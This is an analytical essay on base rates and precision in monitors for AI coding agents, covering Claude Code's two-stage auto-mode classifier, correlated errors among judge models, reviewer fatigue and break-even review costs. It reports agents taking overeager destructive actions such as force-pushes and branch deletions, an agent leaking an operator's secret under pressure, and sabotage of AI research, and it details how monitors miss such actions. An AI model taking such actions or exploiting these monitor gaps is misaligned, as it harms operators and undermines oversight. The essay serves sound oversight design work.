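Current models handle base rates well when a problem states the numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, problems with base rates of 1, 10 and 30 percent. The models came close to the right answers when asked directly. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them increased Sonnet's average error by about one percentage point.

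Smaller models, at least, did worse when the numbers were embedded in short stories. In a follow-up pilot, GPT-4o mini's answers to such problems were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3 8B's by 30. Each average comes from only four problems, and Jhang had switched off the models' reasoning mode.

Solving a problem correctly doesn't guarantee consistent judgement elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models used base rates quite accurately when reasoning about people's professions, but then rated a person who did the same in an equivalent scenario as incompetent and immoral.

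None of these tests measured how models flag agents' actions. A model that reviews shell commands one at a time may have no information about how often such commands do harm. Even if it does, skill at probability problems doesn't change the formula for the precision of its flags.

The people who read the model's verdicts can neglect the base rate too, by taking the share of actions it marks harmful as the share that are harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the two are guaranteed to match only if the judge is perfect. In the notation used for detectors,

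share marked harmful = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the judge has the example detector's error rates and one in a thousand actions is harmful, it marks 1.09 percent of actions as harmful. A designer who reported that figure as the rate of harm would report nearly eleven times the true rate.

### Reading sensitivity as precision

Base-rate neglect can lead designers of an oversight system to make several serious errors. The simplest is to read "catches 90 percent of harms" as "90 percent of flags are right". *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* says that clinicians often make the same mistake with medical tests, and cites a study in which they worked out a test's precision correctly in only 10 percent of cases.

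Sensitivity and precision are equal only when there are as many false flags as misses. In a million actions at a base rate of one in a thousand, the example detector has 100 misses and 9,990 false flags. The two counts would match only if one action in eleven were a harmful misprediction.

The error matters most when a flag triggers a drastic response. Suppose a designer lets each flag cancel the agent's whole task, expecting one cancellation in ten to be needless. If every flag falls in a different task, the detector cancels 10,890 tasks, 9,990 of them needlessly.

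### Carrying the test set's mix into deployment

A designer can also calculate precision correctly but for the wrong population. If harmful mispredictions are more common in the test set than in use, flags will look more precise than they will be in use, and the team can end up buying the wrong detector.

Suppose detector A catches 95 percent of harmful mispredictions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless actions, while detector B catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent. On a test set that is half harmful, A classifies 95 percent of cases correctly and B only 85 percent, so A looks clearly better. In a million real actions, with one in a thousand harmful, the comparison looks very different:

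| | Right flags | False flags | Precision | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 50 |
| **Detector B** | 700 | 1,998 | 26% | 300 |

A catches 250 more harmful mispredictions but raises about 48,000 more false flags. Some teams would accept that and others would not, but they can't tell from the test accuracy that they have this choice.

The same error can affect the scores that reviewers see. If a detector learned its probabilities from training data in which half the actions were harmful, an action it labels "99 percent likely to be harmful" has only about a 9 percent chance of being harmful at a base rate of one in a thousand. The reviewer sees the 99 percent figure, and nothing on the screen indicates that it needs to be adjusted for the lower base rate.

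### Staffing for harms instead of flags

A designer who plans staffing around the number of expected harmful mispredictions can hire too few reviewers. Say a company's agents take a million checked actions a month, and the designer expects 1,000 harmful mispredictions. At five minutes per review, checking those would take 83 hours, or about half of one person's time. But reviewers have to check every flag, and the example detector raises 10,890 of them. Those take about 908 hours, which is full-time work for six people.

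If the company hires only for the 83 hours, the reviewers can spend about 28 seconds on each flag, or they can spend five minutes on each of 1,000 flags and leave the rest unreviewed. If they pick those 1,000 at random, they will find about 83 harmful mispredictions. The detector flags 90 percent of harmful mispredictions, but the whole system stops only 8.3 percent of them if the unreviewed actions go ahead. If those actions wait for review instead, the queue grows and the agents stall.

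When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false, so

number of flags ≈ false-positive rate × number of checked actions

Staffing is one of the easier parts of the design because the team can run the detector on a week of ordinary traffic and count the flags, without labelling anything or knowing the base rate. The count would hardly change even if harm were ten times rarer than the company thought.

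### Inferring careless reviewers from a high approval rate

In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97 percent. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If most prompts are safe, a careful user should approve most of them. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent, only a tenth of a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether a user is paying attention.

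Users who approve 97 percent of prompts reject 30 in every thousand. If only one in the thousand is harmful, at least 29 of the rejected prompts are harmless, and users may have rejected them because they disliked the approach or had changed their minds. The harmful prompt may be among the 970 they approved.

An approval rate can reveal inattention if the team also knows how much of what people review is harmful. Even if every rejection was of a harmful action,

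share of harmful actions rejected ≤ share of all actions rejected / share of all actions that are harmful

With 3 percent of actions rejected and 0.1 percent harmful, the right-hand side is 30, which rules out nothing. But if people review only the example detector's flags, 8.3 percent of which are right, a perfect reviewer would approve 91.7 percent of the flagged actions. A reviewer who approved 99 percent could have stopped at most 12 percent of the harmful ones, which would give the team good reason to worry.

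Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely than commands. They may well do so, but plans also more often contain something to object to. A user can reject a plan because a different design would be simpler, but has little reason to reject a command that lists files. The same gap in rejection rates could therefore appear even if users paid equal attention to both.

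Planted dangerous prompts are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the experimenter knows that each one should be rejected. In Anthropic's own test, people stopped only 13.6 percent of them, so Anthropic may be right about inattention.

A manager who mistakes a high approval rate for carelessness might respond with a rejection quota, which reviewers could meet without reading any prompts. If they had to reject at least 5 percent of prompts and one in a thousand was harmful, they would have to reject at least 49 harmless prompts for each harmful one.

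### Dismissing flags because most are false

A designer who learns that eleven flags in twelve are false may decide that the detector is useless. This is the opposite of base-rate neglect, because the designer gives the base rate full weight and ignores the evidence. Before Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, psychologists had described a milder form of this, calling people "conservative" when they changed their estimates too little in response to new evidence.

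A reviewer checking actions at random would have to check 1,000, on average, to find one harmful misprediction. With the example detector, the reviewer would have to check only about 12 flagged actions. Finding 900 harmful mispredictions would take about 900,000 random reviews, compared with 10,890 reviews of flagged actions.

The share of flags that are false is also a poor guide to which detector to keep. A designer who judged by that share alone would discard the example detector and prefer auto mode as it performed in the test by Ji and colleagues, where most blocks were right but carried almost no information.

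## What repeated and stacked checks do to precision

The calculations so far involved one check on one action. In practice, a detector checks many actions in the same task, and each check is another chance for a false flag. Developers also stack checks, so that a flag counts only if a second check confirms it. The second check removes false flags, but also some correct ones.

### Requiring two checks to agree

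Suppose a team runs two detectors and counts an action as flagged only if both flag it. Detector 1 has sensitivity s₁ and false-positive rate f₁, and detector 2 has s₂ and f₂. For a harmful action,

P(both flag | harm) = s₁ × P(detector 2 flags | harm, detector 1 flagged)

If the detectors' errors are independent given the truth, a flag from detector 1 on a harmful action says nothing about whether detector 2 will flag it too. The last factor is then s₂, and the product is s₁ × s₂. The same reasoning for harmless actions gives f₁ × f₂. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by the odds before the flags gives

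odds after both flags = (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂) × odds before

When detectors are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) proves this for any number of tests and warns against confusing conditional independence with ordinary independence. The flags of two good detectors are always somewhat correlated, because both detectors fire more often on harm. The formula requires only that, among harmless actions, a false flag from one detector does not make a false flag from the other more likely, and that the same holds for misses among harmful actions.

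Here is the example detector (90 percent sensitivity, 1 percent false positives) with an equally good partner whose errors are independent of its own. The table covers a million actions at a base rate of one in a thousand:

| | Right flags | False flags | Precision | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One detector** | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 100 |
| **Flag if both fire** | 810 | 100 | 89% | 190 |
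| **Flag if either fires** | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% | 10 |

Requiring both detectors to flag an action raises the likelihood ratio from 90 to 8,100 but nearly doubles the misses. Accepting a flag from either detector lowers the ratio and reduces the misses. The order of the checks doesn't affect the result, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) shows for medical tests. If both detectors must agree, the team can therefore save computing by running detector 2 only on the 10,890 actions that detector 1 flags.

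At a base rate of one in a million, one flag in 124 is right when the two detectors agree. Requiring a third independent detector to agree would raise precision to 42 percent but reduce sensitivity to 73 percent. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) shows that precision approaches 100 percent as positive results from independent tests accumulate. Adding detectors would therefore be an easy solution to the base-rate problem, but independent detectors are hard to find.

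### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode requires this kind of agreement, blocking an action only if both stages of its classifier flag it. In stage one, the classifier gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, stage two gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason carefully.

Anthropic published error rates for stage one alone and for the full pipeline, but no precisions. The likelihood ratios and precisions below follow from those error rates and the two assumed base rates:

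| | Ordinary actions flagged | Overeager actions missed | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage one** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 11 | 1.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 207 | 17% | 1 in 4,800 |

In a million actions, if one in a thousand is harmful, stage one flags 934 harmful actions and 84,915 harmless ones. Stage two clears about 80,900 of the false flags and 104 of the correct ones.

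Stage two therefore confirms 89 percent of the right flags and 4.7 percent of the false ones, a ratio of 19. Multiplying 11 by 19 gives about 207. This multiplication doesn't assume that the two stages are independent, because it uses stage two's performance on the actions that stage one flagged. Stage two might do better or worse on actions that stage one didn't flag.

A confirming stage can't recover anything that stage one let through, so the pipeline's sensitivity can be no higher than 93.4 percent. The confirming stage also loses some cases that stage one caught. Anthropic examined the pipeline's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the classifier took a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites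 the history on the server. A third check of the same conversation could easily make the same mistake.

### What the error rates rest on

The 17 percent miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions. If that means nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would vary only from 15 to 19 percent across that range, but the number of harmful actions missed would vary from about 90 to 300 per million actions.

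Stage one's miss rate of 6.6 percent is odder, since 6.6 percent of 52 actions is 3.4, which isn't a whole number. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Anthropic also tuned stage one on these same cases, so the miss rate could be higher on new ones.

The 52 cases are overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they are not strictly harmful mispredictions. Because people had noticed all of them, the set would not include a mistaken deletion that looked routine to everyone.

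The 0.4 percent false-positive rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, about 40 of which the pipeline flagged. Anthropic appears to count all 40 as false. If one action in a thousand in this traffic were harmful, the sample would contain ten harmful actions, and at 83 percent sensitivity about 8 of the 40 flags would be right. The false-positive rate would then be 0.32 percent, and precision would be 21 percent instead of 17. If one action in a million were harmful, the sample would almost certainly contain none, and the 0.4 percent would need no correction.

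Chance affects precision about as much. A count of 40 is compatible with an underlying flag rate between 0.29 and 0.54 percent, which puts precision between 13 and 23 percent at a base rate of one in a thousand. A different workload can change precision far more. On the ambiguous requests of Ji and colleagues, the two stages together had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Auto mode has changed since Anthropic measured these rates. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89 percent. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The post gives no new false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot update the precision. If the false-positive rate were still 0.4 percent, a sensitivity of 89 percent would raise precision only from 17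 to 18 percent at a base rate of one in a thousand.

### Errors that two checks share

Designers usually assume that errors are independent, which is the best case. According to *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016), medical tests tend to err together because they may work on a similar biological basis, or because they may all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Detectors for agents can err together for similar reasons. Two language models may have learned from much the same text, and both will recognise the deletion of a whole production database more easily than the deletion of one colleague's branch.

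For confirmation, what matters most is how many of detector 1's false flags detector 2 repeats. In the table below, detector 1 is the example detector, and detector 2 confirms 90 percent of its right flags:

| Share of false flags confirmed | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 89% | 1 in 124 |
| 10% | 45% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 50% | 14% | 1 in 6,200 |
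| 100% | 7.5% | 1 in 12,300 |

In the last row, precision is lower than the 8.3 percent detector 1 achieves alone, because the second check removed only correct flags. Confirmation raises precision only if the second check confirms a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones.

Two detectors can raise the same false flag if both judge a command by its appearance. For example, a force-push to the agent's own branch looks dangerous but is often harmless, so both detectors will flag it. According to *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026), ignoring such dependence biases estimates of how accurate two tests are in combination.

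Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different layers of checks miss the same dangerous actions by agents. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 dangerous ones that a detector should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions, and 5.2 percent got past both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, and 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

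These joint misses hurt when any layer can block an action by itself, but they help a little when both judges have to agree. Because their misses overlapped, both judges caught the same 84 percent of the dangerous actions, compared with the 80 percent expected if their misses were independent.

Confirming one judge's flag with a second helps little if both judges wrongly flag the same actions. The same two judges wrongly flagged 18 and 16 of 379 harmless actions. If these errors were independent, both judges would flag about 0.2 percent of harmless actions, and 30 percent of their joint flags would be right if one action in a thousand were harmful. If the second judge's 16 false flags were all among the first judge's 18, only 2 percent of joint flags would be right, hardly better than with one judge alone.

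Yang found no clear link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but did not establish that they are independent. The rules, which weren't written for cloud services, missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection about them. New rules for that area cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth across all the data, but they caught nothing that three judges together had missed, so they added nothing to the stack.

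More judges add less than their number suggests. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error rate is the same as for

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. By this formula they were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

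Using judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Error correlations between frontier models from different companies were about as high as those among Google's Gemini models. Strong models shared fewer errors with weak ones. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three models from different companies.

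A team can estimate how often both detectors flag the same harmless action from the week of unlabelled traffic that is enough to plan staffing. When harm is rare, that rate is close to the share of all checked actions that both detectors flag.

### False flags over a whole task

Confirmation lowers the false-positive rate per action, but a long task can still collect false flags. The chance that the detector passes one harmless action is 1 − f. If its errors on different actions are independent, the chance that it passes n harmless actions in a row is (1 − f)^n, so

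chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Checked actions per task | f = 1% | f = 0.4% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 18% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 55% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 98% | 63% | 10% |

At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, 55 percent of harmless tasks with 200 checked actions have at least one false flag. Lowering that share to 5 percent would require a rate of about 0.026 percent, or one false flag in 3,900 harmless actions.

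Only checked actions count towards n, so n is much smaller than the total number of actions if most are file reads and edits inside the project. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one team at the business-software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10 percent of its session transcripts. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, 26 harmless checked actions per session would produce the same 10 percent even if every flag were wrong.

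Precision also has to be calculated differently for whole tasks. If each task has 200 checked actions and one action in a thousand is harmful, independently of the others, then 181 of 1,000 tasks contain at least one harmful action. Auto mode flags something in 169 of those 181 tasks and in 451 of the 819 harmless ones, so 27 percent of the 620 flagged tasks contain a harmful action.

This is higher than the 17 percent precision of a single flag, but it doesn't mean the flags are better. In 16 of the 169 tasks, auto mode flagged only harmless actions and let the harmful one pass. A reviewer who opens the first flag in a flagged task still has only a 17 percent chance of finding a harmful action there.

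A flag somewhere in a long task is also weak evidence that the task contains harm. Before looking at flags, we would expect 18 percent of tasks to contain harm, and a flag raises this only to 27 percent. Auto mode flags 93 percent of tasks with harm and 55 percent of those without, a likelihood ratio of 1.7, compared with 207 for a flag on a particular action. If one action in a million is harmful, about one flagged task in 3,000 contains harm. A monitor that reports only whether a task contained a flag therefore discards most of the information the detector produced.

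The disruption from a false flag depends on how the system handles it. Auto mode returns the denial to the agent, which usually finds another route, so Anthropic counts the disruption as a single retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

One false denial may make another more likely, because the agent often tries another way of doing the same thing and the classifier may flag it for the same reason. If false denials were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 79,000 harmless 200-action tasks. If each retry had a 30 percent chance of another false denial, about 7 percent of those tasks would reach the limit of three in a row.

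### Leaks that a probe flagged in advance

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Leonidas Raghav, October 2026) measured both the precision of individual flags and the number of tasks they would interrupt. An agent, Qwen3-32B, held a secret, such as a password-like deploy token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent spent up to 20 rounds asking for it. In some tasks the first agent refused throughout, and in others it eventually gave in.

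Before each call to the model, a probe read the model's internal activity and estimated whether that call would leak the secret. Raghav had set the threshold on separate tasks in which nobody asked for the secret, so that the probe flagged 5 percent of calls there. On the test tasks:

- The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82 percent.
- It flagged 77 of 1,407 calls in tasks where the agent never gave in, or 5.5 percent.
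- It raised 129 flags in all, and 31 of them (24 percent) were right. Another 21 fell on earlier calls in tasks that later leaked.

The precision of 24 percent is high for a detector with this false-positive rate because leaks were common in the test. They made up 38 of the 1,825 scored calls, or about one in 48, because another agent pressed for the secret in every task. Raghav also scored only the calls made after the agent had read the secret, and stopped scoring at the leak. The probe's likelihood ratio was about 15, so at a base rate of one in a thousand, only 1.5 percent of its flags would be right.

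Tasks in which the agent refused throughout had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in 23 calls would be 1 − 0.95^23, the 69 percent mentioned earlier. Because false flags clustered, the 77 flags fell in only 30 of the 51 tasks, or 59 percent. In tasks where the agent refused, the probe flagged 14.3 percent of calls when the secret was an integration code and 1.9 percent when it was a reserve price, so one overall rate hides some situations in which an overseer would see frequent flags.

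Raghav tried a stricter threshold for the case where a flag stops the agent, one that halted only about one in twenty of the tasks in which the agent refused throughout. The probe then caught the leak or an earlier call in 10 of the 38 leaking tasks, or 26 percent. Precision rose to 8 correct flags out of 13.

Even this trade-off is optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold on the test tasks. A threshold set on the training tasks halted 29 percent of the tasks in which the agent refused, instead of the intended 5 percent. A whole-task threshold therefore has to be set on tasks the detector wasn't trained on.

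### Why a second reading of the same input added nothing

Raghav also tried stopping the agent only when the probe and a second detector both flagged the same call. The second detector was either a commercial language model that read the conversation or a simple classifier that Raghav trained on the conversation's words. When at most one in twenty refusing tasks could be halted, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking tasks, one fewer than the probe alone. Pairings with the commercial model caught 5.

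The comparison was with the probe at a stricter threshold, which also removes false flags, so a second check is worth adding only if it does better. At strict thresholds, the text detectors missed most leaks, so requiring their agreement discarded leaks that the probe had caught. They also added little new information. The trained classifier ranked leaking calls almost as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.98, which suggests that both relied on much the same signs in the conversation.

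The test had too few leaking tasks to rule out a modest benefit from the pairings. For the best pairing, the interval for the share of leaks caught runs from 0 to 66 percent. However, Raghav chose all thresholds on the test data, which should have favoured the pairings because they had more thresholds to adjust.

Auto mode's stages also read the same input, and the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 21. But the first stage was deliberately set to over-block. Anthropic doesn't report how well stage two would do alone, so its figures don't show whether combining the stages works better than running stage two on every action. The clearer benefit is efficiency, since at a base rate of one in a thousand only about 8.6 percent of the checked actions need the slower stage.

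Raghav recommends sending flags to a check that uses different information, such as a stronger model, a person, or a test of the reply before it is sent. In this experiment the secrets were exact strings, so a simple search of the reply would have separated the leaks from the false flags. In a similar change to auto mode, Anthropic now gives the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, which shows what the command would destroy.

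When auto mode flags a branch deletion, it helps to look up who last worked on the branch. Suppose auto mode flags 100 deletions, 17 of them harmful, and the lookup finds a colleague's recent work in 95 percent of the harmful cases and 5 percent of the others. Keeping only the flags where the lookup finds such work leaves about 16 harmful deletions and 4 harmless ones. Precision rises from 17 to 80 percent, but the lookup wrongly clears one harmful deletion.

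## When a flag that is usually wrong is worth a reviewer's time

When harm is rare enough, most flags will be false even after a second check or a lookup. Even a flag that is almost certainly wrong can be worth reading, because checking it takes a few minutes and a company could lose its production database if nobody catches a real harm.

### Break-even precision

Suppose that a flagged action will run unless a reviewer stops it. Let q be the precision of the flag, L the loss if a harmful action runs, h the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and c the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of q × h × L. It pays for itself if this is at least c, so

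break-even precision = c / (h × L)

A three-minute review costs 5 dollars if the reviewer costs the company 100 dollars an hour. If a harmful action would cost 100,000 dollars and the reviewer stops 80 percent of the harmful actions flagged, the break-even precision is 5 / 80,000, or 0.00625 percent, which is one right flag in 16,000.

At a base rate of one in a thousand, 8.3 percent of the example detector's flags are right, and each review prevents a loss of about 6,600 dollars on average. At one in a million, only 0.009 percent of flags are right, and the reviewer reads about 11,000 false flags for each right one. The average review still prevents 7.20 dollars of loss, which is more than the 5 dollars it costs.

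Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on what share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. If that share is only 13.6 percent, the break-even precision rises to 0.037 percent. At a base rate of one in a million, a review then prevents only $1.22 of loss, which no longer covers its cost.

| Loss if the action runs | Break-even, reviewer stops 80% | Break-even, reviewer stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
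| **$1,000** | 0.63% (1 in 160) | 3.7% (1 in 27) |
| **$100,000** | 0.00625% (1 in 16,000) | 0.037% (1 in 2,700) |
| **$10 million** | 0.0000625% (1 in 1.6 million) | 0.00037% (1 in 270,000) |

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- L is the average loss from the harmful actions that the detector flags, after the company has recovered what it can from backups.
- A harm that the reviewer stops stays stopped. If the agent does the same damage with another command, the review achieved nothing.
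- The reviewer never stops a harmless action, or does no damage by it. If the reviewer wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless actions and each mistake wastes 20 dollars of work, a review effectively costs 6 dollars, and the break-even precision for the 80 percent reviewer rises to 0.0075 percent.
- Reading one flag doesn't make the reviewer worse at reading the next. This is the least realistic assumption.

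### Setting the threshold by the next flag

Ugarov et al. (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that the best threshold for a warning depends on how harmful misses and false warnings are. A team that lowered its threshold until average precision fell to the break-even level would produce too many flags, because the earlier, more accurate flags would keep the average up while the last ones added fell below break-even.

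The table shows the difference for the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and bell-shaped scores, over a million actions at a base rate of one in a thousand. Each row lowers the threshold, and the last column gives the precision of only the flags that the new threshold adds.

| False-positive rate | Right flags | False flags | Average precision | Precision of added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 222 | 999 | 18% | 18% |
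| 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 752 | 49,950 | 1.5% | 0.63% |
| 10% | 852 | 99,900 | 0.85% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 931 | 199,800 | 0.46% | 0.08% |

Suppose a harmful action costs 2,000 dollars and the reviewer stops 80 percent of them. The break-even precision is then 0.31 percent. The team should loosen the threshold only until the harm prevented by the next flag, on average, equals the cost of reviewing it, which for this detector happens at a false-positive rate of about 4.9 percent. Going from a 5 percent to a 20 percent rate adds flags that cost about 750,000 dollars to review and prevent about 286,000 dollars of harm, even though average precision is above break-even in every row.

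To find that point, a team can have people label a sample of actions that scored just above the threshold. If precision in that sample is above break-even, the team should lower the threshold.

The same reasoning applies when losses differ between actions. A flag's priority then depends on the expected loss, which is precision times L. A flag with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing the deletion of a million-dollar database has an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, so it deserves attention before a flag with a 5 percent chance of preventing a 1,000-dollar mistake, which has an expected loss of 50 dollars.

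### How many dangerous commands people stopped

The 13.6 percent comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

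The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they stopped.

Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, the testers stopped 137 and approved 800. If each flag had gone to them for the final decision, the combined system would have stopped only 13 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers saw no warnings, though, and people might look harder at a command that comes with one.

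Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, catching about 17 percent of those that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. If a review costs 5 dollars and the potential loss is 100,000 dollars, the drop in the testers' rate raises the break-even precision from 0.03 to 0.1 percent. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

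Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were in a study, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike deleting a branch that the agent takes for its own. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. People's false alarms matter too. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that if 1 percent of research projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6 percent of their human auditors' flags would be right.

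The testers answered every permission prompt while trying to finish a coding task. Someone whose job is to review flags could do much better, so the 13.6 percent figure is better evidence about ordinary users than about dedicated reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Reviewer capacity

If a company's agents take 10 million checked actions a day, a 1 percent false-positive rate produces about 100,000 flags a day. At three minutes per flag, reviewing them takes 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour shifts.

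At a base rate of one in a million, the agents attempt ten harmful mispredictions a day and the example detector flags nine. Reviewing the day's flags costs 500,000 dollars. This prevents 720,000 dollars of loss if reviewers stop 80 percent of the flagged mispredictions, but only about 122,000 dollars if they stop 13.6 percent.

Even if the reviews would be worth the money, the company may be unable to find 625 reviewers. Suppose it has 50, who can read 8,000 flags a day. If they pick flags at random, they will see a harmful action on only about half the days. If the detector's scores follow bell curves and the reviewers take the 8,000 highest-scoring actions, they will see six or seven harmful ones a day. When reviewers are scarce, reading one flag means leaving another unread, so the break-even precision is higher than wages alone suggest.

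Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds that each review may also make the reviewer worse. The study starts from 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan labelled as safe (42), in need of approval (52) or to be blocked (31). Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

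r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews. Each later review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent.

Turan then varied the share of actions that go to the reviewer and counted how many dangerous ones got through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer was too tired to notice:

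| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. One person labeled the 125 actions, which were mostly hard cases, and two thirds of them count as dangerous, so the study doesn't describe ordinary traffic.

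Tiredness should be a bigger problem when harm is rare, because nearly every additional review uses up attention on a harmless action. Suppose the 625 reviewers each read 160 flags a shift, and each tires as in Turan's model with a capacity of 25. Their average catch rate is 42 percent, and they stop about 3.8 of the nine flagged harms a day. If the company tightens the threshold so that each reads only the 40 highest-scoring flags, the detector flags about 7.9 harms and the reviewers catch 94 percent of them, or 7.4. That is nearly twice as many harms stopped with a quarter of the flags. The figures depend on the assumed curve and on bell-shaped scores, but they show why a team should measure its reviewers' catch rate at different workloads before it adds flags.

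### How rare targets affect reviewers

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly with pictures, such as X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage task in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Like a stricter threshold on a detector, this reluctance leads to more misses and usually fewer false alarms. The reluctance is reasonable if both errors cost about the same, but in the main example a miss costs 20,000 times as much as a review.

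When a reviewer sees only flagged actions, the share of those actions that are targets is the precision of the flags. The example detector's 8.3 percent is within the 1 to 30 percent range that Caruso and colleagues covered, but 0.009 percent is far below it. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

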